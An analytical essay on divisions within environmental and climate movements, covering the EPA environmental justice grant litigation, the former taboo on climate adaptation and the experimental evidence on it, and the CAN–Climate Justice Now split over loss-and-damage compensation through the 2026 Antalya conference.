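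Regulations took longer to remove. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against discriminatory effects (Federal Register). But EPA's own Title VI rules remained on the books, and the agency had to follow a formal procedure to change them. K&L Gates' *Environmental Justice Update* (2026) reported that EPA sent the final repeal to the White House for review on 11 August 2026 and had not published it by the end of the month.

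### The fight over the grants

Eleven community groups and six cities sued the federal government in South Carolina in March 2025. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Sustainability Institute v. Trump*, the government did not contest that it had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to act arbitrarily or against a statute, but argued that the case was in the wrong court. In May, Judge Richard Gergel ordered the government to restore 32 grants despite this objection. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, threw out the order in January 2026.

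The objection about courts was strong. A federal grant resembles a contract, and claims for money under government contracts generally go to a special court, the Court of Federal Claims. Under an August 2025 Supreme Court decision about medical research grants, an ordinary district court can strike down an agency's policy of cancelling grants but probably can't order the agency to pay them. Grant recipients could therefore prove in one court that the cancellation was illegal and still have to ask another court for the money.

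The plaintiffs then challenged the decision to close the whole programme. On 11 June 2026 Judge Gergel declared that decision "arbitrary and capricious and unlawful", because Congress had told EPA to award grants and had made the money available until 30 September 2026. But he declined to make EPA run the programme or to extend the deadline, calling this relief impractical.

EPA responded that the ruling required nothing more of it (NOTUS, *EPA Must Fund Environmental Grants It Illegally Canceled, Judge Rules*). On 22 July Gergel wrote that the agency was defying the court and had to administer the programme until the deadline. EPA asked for a delay, arguing that it lacked the staff and money and had eliminated its environmental justice offices. Gergel refused on 3 August (States Newsroom, *Courts rule Trump administration can’t cancel $22B in climate grants*, 2026). But on 20 August the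 Fourth Circuit voted two to one to pause the July order while it considered the appeal (Clark, *Appeals court sides with EPA on climate grant pause*, 2026).

The plaintiffs asked the full appeals court to reconsider and asked Gergel to suspend the deadline. According to Inside Climate News' *Underserved Communities Again Ask Courts to Restore Justice Grant Funding*, they warned that the government might otherwise win by delaying until the deadline passed. The deadline passed on 30 September. *Environmental Justice Grants Face Legal Test* (Jones, 2026) found no final ruling on the appeal by 21 October.

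There may also be less money left to recover. In July 2025 Congress took back the programme's "unobligated" funds, which the government had not yet legally committed to anyone. Suppose EPA had awarded a town $20 million and paid out $1 million before cancelling the grant. The town may still have a claim to the other $19 million if it was committed when Congress acted, but if the cancellation had already released the money, it went back to the Treasury.

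EPA argues that all of it went back. Gergel rejected the agency's argument that this ended the case, but the D.C. Circuit left the question open in a parallel lawsuit, *Appalachian Voices v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). On 21 July 2026, it revived the suit and sent it back for a lower judge to decide whether any useful remedy remained, noting that the answer might depend on facts not yet settled.

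### How well each gain held

| Gain | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton's order of 1994 | President's signature | Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025 |
| Justice40 and the 2023 order | President's signature | Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025 |
| EPA's environmental justice offices | Agency decision | EPA closed them in 2025 |
| Title VI rules on discriminatory effects | Regulation | EPA sent their repeal for final review in August 2026 |
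| Block grants | Act of Congress | EPA cancelled them in February 2025, a judge found this unlawful in June 2026, and the deadline passed during the appeal |

Legal form affected how long gains lasted, but Clinton's order, the easiest to revoke, still survived almost 31 years, including Trump's first term. One likely reason is that it required so little that no president found it worth revoking. Trump revoked it only in his second term, after Biden had devoted offices and billions of dollars to the same cause.

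The grants had the strongest legal basis, and the plaintiffs could sue over them, which nobody could do over the orders. Even so, the administration cancelled the grants about five weeks after taking office, and by the summer of 2026 EPA was citing a lack of staff as a reason not to resume them. A statute makes a movement more likely to win in court, but it does not guarantee that an unwilling agency will do the work in time.

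Some states now offer firmer protection. According to K&L Gates, an Illinois law signed in August 2026 adds checks on air permits in heavily burdened areas and writes into statute commitments the state made in a 2024 agreement with EPA. A 2020 New Jersey law requires reviews of pollution in such communities, though the state's supreme court agreed in July 2026 to hear a challenge to the rules. Both laws reach individual permits, which Clinton's order never did, but they don't protect residents of other states, such as Mississippi.

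### Who defended the programme

Part of the environmental mainstream defended the programme. Earthjustice helped to bring the parallel lawsuit in June 2025 with the Southern Environmental Law Center and two other legal organisations, as it announced in *Nonprofits, Tribes and Local Governments Sue Trump Administration*. Earthjustice began in 1971 as the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, and this was its first class action. e-mc2.gr's *First-of-a-kind US class-action lawsuit would force EPA to reinstate $3bn climate program* reports that 23 grant recipients were among the plaintiffs, including the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, which had helped to write the 2019 joint climate platform.

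The Sierra Club, NRDC and EDF did not bring either case. They may have lobbied or given other help, so their absence from the court papers is only weak evidence that they stood aside. The lawyers who did appear and their clients both wanted EPA to obey Congress. Nobody had to settle whether a refinery may buy permits or who should sit on the board of a conservation group.

The programme had also let community groups deal with the federal government without going through a national environmental group. Once the government stopped paying, these groups needed national lawyers, so the attack on the grants probably did more than the grants to bring the two wings together.

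## Taboo: climate adaptation among advocates of cutting emissions

Climate policy has two main parts. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Adaptation means adjusting to the effects of climate change, for example by building sea walls or planting drought-resistant crops. Most people who work on climate change now support both, but in the 1990s many advocates of emission cuts avoided discussing adaptation and distrusted people who raised it.

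Environmental justice activists had wanted jobs, money and a say in decisions. Advocates of adaptation mainly wanted the climate movement to discuss adaptation, and their critics thought the discussion itself would do harm.

A subject is taboo within a movement when members treat any discussion of it as disloyal. A taboo differs from a disagreement about priorities. Suppose one campaigner wants to spend 90% of a climate budget on clean energy and 10% on flood defences, while another wants to split it evenly. They can argue about costs and benefits, and evidence might change their minds. But if the first accuses the second of helping the oil companies by mentioning flood defences at all, their argument is about loyalty, and evidence about flood defences won't settle it.

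### How far the taboo was real

The best-known evidence of the taboo is a sentence in *Earth in the Balance*, a 1992 book by Al Gore, then a US senator. The sentence became famous among climate researchers in February 2007, when *Nature* published *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a commentary by Roger Pielke Jr., Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz. They wrote that Gore had opposed adaptation as a kind of laziness and "an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time".

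They left out the beginning of Gore's sentence. He called "believing that we can adapt to just about anything" lazy, and a person can reject that belief and still want sea walls. His later admission is better evidence. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes what he told *The Economist* that year: "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention."

The commentary also compared environmentalists' distaste for adaptation to the religious right's distaste for sex education, because each group feared encouraging the behaviour it wanted to stop. The comparison came from a 1998 text that Rayner co-wrote. Pielke complained separately of the "abuse" that advocates of adaptation received and, in *LA Times on Adaptation* (2008), recalled naming them "nonskeptical heretics", people who accept climate science but reject common assumptions about climate policy.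 These accounts all come from one side of the quarrel, but the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who was not part of it, described the same taboo among environmentalists in 2009.

Judging by the early treaties, diplomats could discuss adaptation but gave priority to cutting emissions. The UN climate convention of 1992 requires every country to prepare programmes for adaptation as well as mitigation, and requires rich countries to help especially vulnerable developing countries pay for adaptation. But the convention's stated objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. At their first conference, in 1995, its members divided support for adaptation into three stages and at first paid only for studies and planning. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding emission targets for rich countries, but no comparable targets for adaptation.

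The convention also defines climate change as only the change that human activity causes. Pielke (2005) argued in *Misdefining ‘‘climate change’’* that this definition biases policy against adaptation. A coastal town might need a $10 million wall against the storms it already gets, and a $1 million extension for the sea-level rise that emissions will cause. A climate fund that follows the definition would pay only for the extension, which is useless to a town that can't afford the wall. The 2007 commentary gave a real case from the Philippines, where officials had begun to plan for a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year but overlooked groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more.

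An accounting rule can produce this kind of bias even if no one treats raising the subject as disloyal. Some of the hostility also had other causes. Later in 2007 Prins and Rayner called on governments to abandon the Kyoto Protocol. The blog post *Adaptation and Mitigation* (2007) accused the economist John Quiggin of reading them as if they wanted adaptation in place of mitigation, although they had written that the two "must go hand in hand". Quiggin replied in the comments that the blogger, following Pielke, was the one reducing the debate to a single dimension. Prins and Rayner were attacking the main treaty that limited emissions, so its supporters had reason to object whatever they thought of adaptation.

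The evidence therefore suggests that adaptation was taboo among campaigners and some politicians, but not across the whole field. Diplomats negotiated over adaptation and scientists studied it throughout the 1990s, though it received much less money and attention than mitigation.

### The moral hazard argument

Campaigners had reason to be cautious. In 1997 the geographer Robert Kates described a school of "adaptationists" who thought markets and ordinary adjustment would be enough to deal with climate change, so governments need not do much about emissions. Advocates of emission cuts could reasonably suspect that such people were praising adaptation as an excuse for delay.

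The suspicion rests on moral hazard, the worry that protection against a harm weakens the effort to prevent it. The term comes from insurance, where a person insured against theft may be less careful about locking the door. The moral hazard argument about adaptation has five premises.

1. When people hear about adaptation, they expect climate change to do less harm.
2. People who expect less harm give less support to mitigation.
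3. Weaker support leads to higher emissions.
4. The extra emissions do more harm than the adaptation prevents.
5. Advocates can avoid this by keeping quiet about adaptation.

The first premise is plausible, but so is its opposite, because a plan to raise the local sea wall may convince residents that the sea is rising.

If adaptation leads people to expect less harm, they may be right to want less mitigation. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage. Paying $80 to avoid emitting it is worthwhile, but not if sea walls and hardier crops reduce the damage to $70. Moral hazard in the strict sense arises when someone else bears the harm. For example, a rich country that protects its own coast has less reason to cut its emissions, which still harm countries that can't afford protection.

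This version of the moral hazard argument is good, but it doesn't apply to all adaptation. If rich countries had to pay for adaptation in poor ones, each tonne they emitted would add to their bill, giving them more reason to cut emissions. The argument is therefore a better objection to London relying on its flood barrier than to rich countries funding adaptation in Bangladesh.

The third premise assumes that governments follow public opinion on emissions, which they do only loosely. The fourth depends on quantities and timing. As Pielke and colleagues pointed out, emission cuts take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate, so they cannot protect people from floods in the next few years.

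The fifth premise is the only one that supports making adaptation taboo rather than just worrying about it, and it is probably the weakest. Campaigners could not stop people from discussing adaptation after storms. Their silence also let opponents of emission cuts be the ones to explain adaptation and present it as an alternative to mitigation.

### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested the first two premises since the 2010s. If people treat adaptation as a substitute for cutting emissions, learning about adaptation should lower their support for cuts, an effect psychologists call risk compensation. If learning about adaptation makes the danger of climate change more vivid, support should rise, an effect they call risk salience.

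*Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate* (Evans, Milfont and Lawrence, 2014) compared people who had first answered questions about adapting to local sea-level rise with people who had not. Those who had answered the questions were more willing to reduce their own emissions, whether or not they believed strongly in climate change.

Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, gave 2,000 Americans different versions of a short news article about a proposed rise in the petrol tax. Some versions mentioned costs of coping with a warmer climate, such as higher electricity bills. The control version mentioned only an "environmental catastrophe". The researchers reported in The Conversation that mentioning the costs modestly increased support for the tax, and that the increase was larger when the news article gave a figure of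 $500 a year. This is a weak test of moral hazard, though, because the taboo's defenders feared that adaptation would sound reassuring, and higher electricity bills don't sound reassuring.

A British experiment in 2014 tested the original worry more directly. It assigned 800 people to read about either mitigation or adaptation, by either individuals or the government. On average, those who read about adaptation were no less supportive of emission cuts than those who read about mitigation. Among people who had worried little about climate change beforehand, the adaptation texts led to more belief in climate change and more support for mitigation than the mitigation texts did. These differences were small, and because everyone read one text or the other, the experiment could not show how either compared with no text.

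*Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) reports the most detailed test. The researchers recruited 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a 90-second video presenting cover crops, which protect the soil, as a way to make a farm more resilient. A second watched a video presenting the same crops as a way to reduce agriculture's effect on the climate. The third watched no video. The farmers then rated their support for a national agreement to cut agricultural emissions on a scale from 1 to 7.

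| Group | Mean support | Share in favour (5 or higher) | Share who later applied for a cover-crop subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 4.47 | 54% | 15.4% |
| Mitigation video | 4.80 | 66% | 16.8% |
| Adaptation video | 4.92 | 75% | 15.6% |

Compared with no video, the adaptation video raised support by about 0.44 points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. Only 369 farmers answered the questions needed for this comparison. The two videos' effects did not differ reliably, so part of the increase may have come from watching any video on the subject. Farmers who strongly opposed the agreement did not change their minds, and neither video changed how many farmers applied for the subsidy.

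Byfuglien and colleagues also summarise five experiments by Urban and others, who surveyed people in four countries in 2021. In two of them, thinking about adaptation made people more favourable to mitigation.

None of these experiments found that reading or hearing about adaptation lowered average support for cutting emissions. This is fairly good evidence against the first two premises as applied to ordinary citizens who encounter the topic once. But the researchers mostly measured attitudes within minutes, and nobody told participants that adaptation would solve the problem. The experiments also don't show whether a finance minister who has just paid for flood defences becomes less willing to pay for wind farms.

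Surveys suggest that most people do not see adaptation and mitigation as rivals. *Hand in Hand* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2015) surveyed two groups of Europeans, of 616 and 309 people, and found that those who favoured one response usually favoured the other, for similar reasons. The United States is a partial exception, as *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) found that Republicans supported adaptation more than mitigation. Campaigners might use adaptation to reach such voters, but politicians might equally offer it to them instead of emission cuts.

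### How adaptation became respectable

The taboo faded before most of these experiments took place. Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in 2005, and Pielke and colleagues used it to argue that people needed protection from storms whatever happened to emissions. As greenhouse gases kept accumulating, advocates could no longer present cutting emissions as enough to prevent climate change.

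Poor countries had pressed for adaptation throughout. They had emitted little and could do little to slow the warming, but they already faced droughts and floods. Successive UN climate conferences gave them more of what they wanted.

| Year | Conference | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Marrakesh | Governments created three funds that could support adaptation, and a process for the poorest countries to list their most urgent needs |
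| 2002 | Delhi | A declaration called for more attention to adaptation |
| 2007 | Bali | Governments made adaptation one of four pillars of the talks on a new agreement |
| 2010 | Cancún | Governments agreed that adaptation must have the same priority as mitigation |
| 2015 | Paris | The Paris Agreement set a global goal on adaptation and called for a balance between adaptation and mitigation in finance |

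Gore changed his position on adaptation in 2008, on the grounds that "poor countries are vulnerable and need our help". Pielke welcomed this, but warned that adaptation would stay an afterthought as long as governments counted it as a cost of failing to cut emissions. *From moral motivations to material interests* (Young, Dablander and Aron, 2026) goes further and proposes building a mass climate movement around adaptation, because moral appeals have recruited too few people. Many campaigners in the 1990s would have expected this to destroy the movement.

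### What poor countries still lack

Adaptation is now respectable, but it is still underfunded. Every year the UN Environment Programme compares what adaptation will cost developing countries with the public money they receive for it from abroad. According to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026), its latest report estimates that these countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. In 2024 they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion, about a tenth of that and only $1 billion more than the year before. The estimate excludes what private companies will have to spend to protect themselves, which could double the amount needed.

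In Glasgow in 2021, governments agreed to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level to about $40 billion by 2025. Citing the 2025 edition of the UN report, the climate news site Carbon Brief reported that rich countries were on course to miss this target. The outlook in the 2026 edition is slightly better, because development banks probably lent much more in 2025. At the 2025 conference in Brazil, governments called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. That would provide $85 billion to $120 billion a year, which would cover 20% to 29% of the need after inflation.

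The Paris Agreement asked for a balance between finance for mitigation and adaptation, but by the OECD's count, about 60% of the climate finance from rich countries in 2022 went to mitigation and 28% to adaptation. A lingering preference for mitigation among donors may explain part of the gap, but there are simpler explanations that would hold even if everyone in the climate movement talked about adaptation constantly. A solar farm sells electricity and can repay a loan, while a sea wall usually earns nothing. Emission cuts in Kenya also benefit a taxpayer in Germany, whereas most of the benefit of a Kenyan flood defence stays in Kenya.

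The two causes still conflict in negotiations. At the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, governments failed to agree on a final political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance, while many developing countries criticised the lack of a decision on a $120 billion adaptation target. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They say many developing countries saw the draft as already skewed towards mitigation.

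Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that the delegates did agree on some practical matters, including moving the Adaptation Fund, one of the three Marrakesh funds, from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement while keeping developing countries' majority on its board. On the four-state scale, the relationship between the two causes is coexistence, because they share a treaty and a conference but have separate funds and targets and compete for space in the final text.

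### The Gates memo

In October 2025 Bill Gates, who had spent billions of dollars on clean energy and global health, published a memo called *Three tough truths about climate*. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, above all for the poorest people, but would not end humanity. He argued that the climate movement focused too much on near-term emission targets and should judge its work by how much it improved lives, and that health and economic growth were the best protection for poor countries. The 2007 commentary had made a similar argument when it described adaptation as part of development.

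Many critics disputed the substance of Gates's memo. The climate scientist Michael Mann replied that Gates had things backwards, because climate change was the greatest threat to developing countries. The economist Jeffrey Sachs called the memo vague and unhelpful. Others objected that Gates had set the two aims against each other, since a government can pay for vaccines and also close coal plants. The dispute was mostly an open argument about priorities, and Gates's critics did not treat adaptation as an improper subject.

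The old fear about opponents came true in one respect when President Donald Trump announced that Gates had admitted to being wrong and that the "war on the climate change hoax" was won. Gates called this a gross misreading, and the memo does say that every tenth of a degree of warming avoided is valuable. But Trump had ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement nine months earlier, so the memo gave him something to quote rather than a reason to change policy. An opponent's use of a statement does not by itself show that the statement did damage.

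### Which lines the rift followed

Among Western advocates, the split followed demographic and status lines only weakly. Nobody seems to have counted the two sides by race, sex or class, but the best-known people on both were American or British men with high office or university posts. Gore had far more political power than Pielke or Rayner. Still, the advocates of adaptation worked at Oxford, the London School of Economics and large American universities, and could publish in *Nature* and *The Atlantic Monthly*. They complained of abuse and suspicion, which are real harms, but not of poverty or lack of credentials.

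Governments did divide by wealth and nationality, though never completely. Poor countries asked for adaptation, while rich countries preferred to talk about emissions. But small island states need both sea walls and for the rest of the world to stop burning fossil fuels, and some of them sided with the EU at Antalya. Many poor countries also asked for compensation for harm that nobody had prevented, known as loss and damage, which set them against rich governments more directly.

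Western campaigners distrusted Western colleagues who came from similar backgrounds and agreed with them about the science, because they feared that discussing adaptation would help their opponents. This strategic fear was enough to cause a rift that the international divide does not explain. The silence about adaptation may have lasted partly because few of these campaigners lived in places where they were likely to die for lack of a sea wall.

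## Blame and compensation: climate justice movements and mainstream climate groups

The demand for loss-and-damage compensation divided campaigners as well as governments. Most of the older environmental groups treated climate change as a shared problem that all countries needed to manage, while climate justice groups treat it as a wrong that some people have done to others, who are owed redress.

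Treating climate damage as a wrong rather than a shared problem can change who pays for it. Suppose a flood does $100 million of damage in a country that has emitted almost nothing, and two other countries could pay for it. The first has 70% of their combined income but only 40% of their combined past emissions. If the flood is a shared problem, it makes sense to divide the cost by income, and the first country pays $70 million. If the flood is a wrong, the cost is divided by past emissions, so the first pays $40 million and the second, poorer country pays $60 million. A country that pays as a donor can also give less than the damage, attach conditions and stop when money is tight, which it can't do if it owes the money as a debt.

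The case for a debt rests on the ordinary principle that a factory which poisons a river should pay the people downstream, even if it broke no rule at the time. The objection that people who burned coal in 1900 did not know what it would do and are now dead is much weaker than it once was, because people have emitted more than half of all fossil carbon dioxide since about 1990, when governments were already negotiating a climate treaty. It is harder to say who owes the debt. China now emits more than any other country but counts as a developing country in the UN talks. Campaigners who mainly want fast emission cuts may also see little use in starting a negotiation with an accusation.

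### The break between 2007 and 2009

The Climate Action Network (CAN), an alliance of environmental organisations, has lobbied at UN climate talks since they began. In *The fracturing of the climate network*, the political scientist Joshua Busby (2015) writes that CAN described climate change in scientific terms as a planetary emergency and relied on technical competence to influence delegates.

In December 2007, during the UN conference in Bali, another group of organisations founded Climate Justice Now! Angus, in *After Bali*, counts 21 organisations at the founding meeting, while other accounts give 30. According to WRM's *Coalition created to intensify actions to prevent and respond to climate change*, the founders included the peasant movement La Vía Campesina, the Freedom from Debt Coalition from the Philippines and Friends of the Earth International. In its founding statement, Climate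 Justice Now! (2007) attacked "false solutions" such as carbon offsets, carbon trading for forests, agrofuels and trade liberalisation. US environmental justice groups were making a similar objection to carbon trading at home.

The founders of Climate Justice Now! (CJN) wanted to cooperate "with other groups" as well as among themselves, and they did not announce a secession. The Indonesia campaign Down to Earth traces the network to a forum in Bali that included WWF and Greenpeace's South-East Asian branch. Carbon Trade Watch's *Climate Justice Now! statement* (2008) records that in November 2008 the coalition adopted a short statement of unity and opened its membership to any organisation that supported it. CJN grew to several hundred groups, many from the global South, but it became a rival to the Climate Action Network (CAN), with few members in common. Friends of the Earth had links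 to both networks, but Busby reports that it was neither interested in brokering between them nor able to.

In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, and tens of thousands of campaigners came too. CAN's partners organised a family-friendly march. Climate justice groups marched as a separate bloc, and a few people broke windows and spray-painted buildings. Danish police arrested more than 700 people that morning. The remaining justice marchers drummed and chanted about half a mile from the other activists in front of the conference centre, under banners that read "change the system, not the climate". *Networks in Contention* (Hadden, 2015), the main study of the split, opens with this march.

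Later in the conference, the justice groups took direct action, which led the organisers to restrict access for all campaigners in the final days. CAN's lobbyists therefore lost access partly because of tactics they had not chosen, which gave them a practical reason to resent the other network.

### What Hadden measured

Jennifer Hadden wanted to know why some organisations lobbied while others protested. She suspected that an organisation's tactics depended on its allies as well as on how radical it was, because allies share information and resources and teach each other what kinds of behaviour are acceptable.

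To test this, Hadden collected data on climate organisations, including their characteristics, forms of action and ties to one another. The study also drew on interviews, hundreds of hours of observation, a count of protest events and an analysis of governments' speeches. The network data showed two main blocs, one around CAN and the other around CJN, each with a smaller set of groups around it.

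Hadden's central test used organisations' ties to other groups in one year to predict their tactics in the next. If allies influence tactics, a development charity that worked with five protest groups in 2008, for example, would be more likely to protest in 2009 than a charity of similar size and aims that worked only with lobbying groups. Hadden found this pattern across the organisations in the data, and Busby judges that the analysis largely rules out the main alternative explanation, that groups copied protests they had seen in the media.

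Using earlier ties makes it less likely that protesting in 2009 caused them, but groups already planning to protest may still have looked for like-minded allies a year ahead. Busby objects that the study counted everything from a demonstration to property damage and violence as "contention". Many CAN members were comfortable with an occasional demonstration, and Greenpeace, which became famous for direct action, belonged to the conventional bloc. A measure that separated these tactics might have shown a narrower gap, or one mainly about whether to break the law.

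If Hadden is right, separation can reinforce itself even if the original disagreement was small. Once few organisations belong to both networks, each side learns its tactics from people who already agree with it.

### North and South, inside and outside

The main demographic difference between the networks was nationality. CAN grew out of environmental organisations in rich countries, while CJN gave more room to groups from the South and to indigenous peoples, women and peasant farmers. But CAN also had Southern members, and CJN's founders included Northern groups such as the Transnational Institute in Amsterdam and the Global Justice Ecology Project in the United States.

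Groups' status depended on their access to negotiators. CAN's members had spent two decades learning the procedures and getting to know the delegates. According to *Networks in Contention*, people in the more confrontational groups spent most of their time in Copenhagen planning protests, making banners, attending an alternative forum, speaking to the press and meeting other activists. Some of them lacked access, and some thought access was worth little because the talks would only produce more carbon trading. Either reason would have kept them out of the building, so we can't infer from their absence how far they had been excluded.

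Hadden found that the justice network persuaded a few governments, including those of Bolivia and Venezuela, to adopt its language, and that moderate campaigners used it in later negotiations. Busby, writing in 2015, called this "pretty slim pickings". That was fair at the time, although loss and damage had begun to give the language a practical use.

### From an insurance pool to a fund

Small island states had made the demand long before CJN existed. In 1991, while governments were drafting the UN climate convention, Vanuatu proposed on the islands' behalf an insurance pool to compensate low-lying countries for sea-level rise. Industrialised countries would have had to fund it. Half of each country's share would have depended on its national income, to reflect ability to pay, and half on its carbon dioxide emissions, to reflect responsibility. A country with 20% of the group's income and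 30% of its emissions would therefore have paid 25% of the total. Governments rejected the pool, and the 1992 convention mentions insurance only as something to consider.

For the next two decades the talks were mostly about cutting emissions, and later about adaptation. Governments began a work programme on loss and damage in 2010. In Warsaw in 2013, days after Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines, they created the Warsaw International Mechanism. Its job was to gather knowledge, coordinate and encourage support, and it had no money for victims.

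Poor countries won recognition of loss and damage in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which gave it an article separate from adaptation. In return, the United States and other rich countries obtained a sentence in the accompanying decision under which the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

In 2021 developing countries asked for a dedicated source of money, but were given only a dialogue. They succeeded the next year in Egypt, after floods had covered much of Pakistan, which was then chairing the main bloc of developing countries. The EU dropped its opposition late in the conference and the United States followed. According to *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*, from the climate convention's secretariat (UNFCCC), governments decided to create the fund at that 2022 conference and to make it operational at the 2023 conference in Dubai. In Dubai they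 repeated that the fund did not involve liability or compensation. They also made all contributions voluntary and did not agree on how to secure enough money (Climate Funds Update, 2026).

### What the fund has received and paid

The fund opened its first call for proposals in November 2025. *Loss & Damage Fund*, by Palmuu (2026) for the Third World Network, lists the fund's accounts as of 7 July 2026. Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) and The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026) give later figures.

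| Item | Amount | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pledged | $822 million | September | Carbon Brief |
| Pledged, but with no signed agreement | $197 million | July | Palmuu |
| Signed, but not yet received | $128 million | July | Palmuu |
| Available, before deducting sums set aside | $474 million | July | Palmuu |
| Set aside for the first round of requests | $342 million | July | Palmuu |
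| Requested by developing countries | $2.8 billion | July | Palmuu |
| Paid to any country | Nothing | 27 October | The Kathmandu Post |

If every pledge were paid in full, the money would cover less than a third of the 176 requests already made. Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap* quotes an estimate from the fund's developing-country board members of $395 billion in economic damage for 2025 alone, about 480 times the total pledged.

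ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) blames much of the delay in payments on the World Bank, which hosts the fund. Governments had chosen the bank partly because they expected its existing arrangements to be faster. Even if the bank has slowed payments, that wouldn't explain why pledges are small.

The first emergency came on 26 August 2026, when a collapse of rock and ice in the Himalayas sent floods through Nepal and killed more than 1,400 people. Nepal asked for $20 million, the most it could request for one project. On 22 October the board provisionally set aside $21.6 million, while recovery and reconstruction were estimated to cost $4.7 billion. Sibi Arasu's *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (Associated Press, 2026) calls this the fund's first payout, but CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) notes that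 the money still needed final approval. Disaster-hit countries were still waiting at the end of November, according to SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026).

CNA calls the Nepal money aid, while Nepal asked for "financial compensation". Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a campaign statement, calls for such finance to be rooted in reparations. Under the FRLD's own rules, Nepal has no right to the money. The payment would be worth the same to Nepal whatever it was called, but no one would be obliged to pay again unless the money were a debt.

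### The court and the Antalya conference

The International Court of Justice strengthened the argument for a climate debt in July 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked for its opinion after a campaign that Pacific law students began and Vanuatu led. The judges held unanimously that states have legal duties to protect the climate under general international law as well as the climate treaties. A state that breaches these duties may have to end the breach and make full reparation to the states it has injured. The court also rejected the argument that the climate treaties had displaced the ordinary rules on state responsibility, which weakens the protection that rich countries thought they had obtained in Paris.

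The opinion is not binding, names no guilty state and awards no money. A country seeking compensation would still have to show that another state breached a duty and that the breach had a sufficiently direct and certain causal link to its losses. In Nepal's case, scientists found that warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that held the mountainside together. That connects the flood to climate change, but a claim against a particular government would also have to connect the flood to that government's unlawful conduct.

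Rich governments did not act in 2026 as if the court had required them to pay. Palmuu reports that when the fund's board met in July, they wanted it to "encourage" new contributions rather than "urge" them, and they opposed holding a pledging event that year. The board chose "urge" but did not agree to the event.

At the November conference in Antalya, developing countries wanted governments to instruct the fund to develop a way to pay quickly after disasters. The EU objected that this would micromanage the board. In *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, Jinghann Hong (2026) reports that the adopted text only encourages the board to learn from its recent experience, including Nepal's case. The text also drops a line recognising that adequate and predictable resources are important. Hong writes for the Third World Network and had spoken for environmental groups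 at the board's July meeting, so the account comes from one side, but it quotes the successive drafts. Carbon Brief likewise describes the outcome on support for disaster-hit countries as fairly limited or procedural.

### When the mainstream groups joined

Mainstream organisations had taken up loss and damage by the end of 2012, when WWF joined the development charities ActionAid and CARE in calling for an international mechanism to address it. At the Warsaw conference a year later, WWF, Greenpeace and Oxfam walked out with Friends of the Earth and other justice groups to protest against the lack of progress. Members of both networks had joined the same confrontational protest, four years after the separate marches in Copenhagen. By 2021 CAN was campaigning for dedicated funding for loss and damage.

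One explanation is that the mainstream's membership changed. CAN had about 500 member organisations around the time of Copenhagen and now has more than 1,900, in over 130 countries. Tasneem Essop, a South African, has led it since 2019, and Harjeet Singh, an Indian campaigner who had worked on loss and damage at ActionAid, later became its head of global political strategy. Leaders like them probably made loss and damage more prominent within CAN. But WWF had endorsed a mechanism for it well before either was appointed, and Southern groups may have joined CAN because it had already begun to take their demands seriously.

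Pressure from Southern governments fits the timing better. They had raised the matter in 1991, and their 2010 work programme gave lobbyists a specific process to influence. Organisations that advise delegates can't easily ignore a subject on which more than a hundred delegations want advice. This pressure has continued at the fund. According to Drilled's *Nepal Floods Put Climate Loss and Damage Fund to the Test*, board members from Africa, the Asia-Pacific region and the least developed countries requested an emergency meeting within a week of the floods.

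The demand was also concrete, so a conservation group could support a fund for flood victims without deciding whether capitalism caused climate change, or whether the money was aid or reparations. But such a proposal had been available since 1991, and it didn't unite anyone for twenty years. Southern governments therefore probably did most to move the mainstream groups. The fund gave those groups something they could support without accepting the whole justice programme, and the new members helped to sustain the demand. This ranking rests mainly on the order of events, since nobody seems to have tested the three explanations against each other.

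The mainstream groups have not accepted everything CJN stood for. EDF and several large conservation organisations still promote carbon credits, including credits for protecting forests, which CJN had listed as false solutions. Many mainstream groups also prefer to ask for public finance or taxes on polluters without putting a figure on a historical debt.

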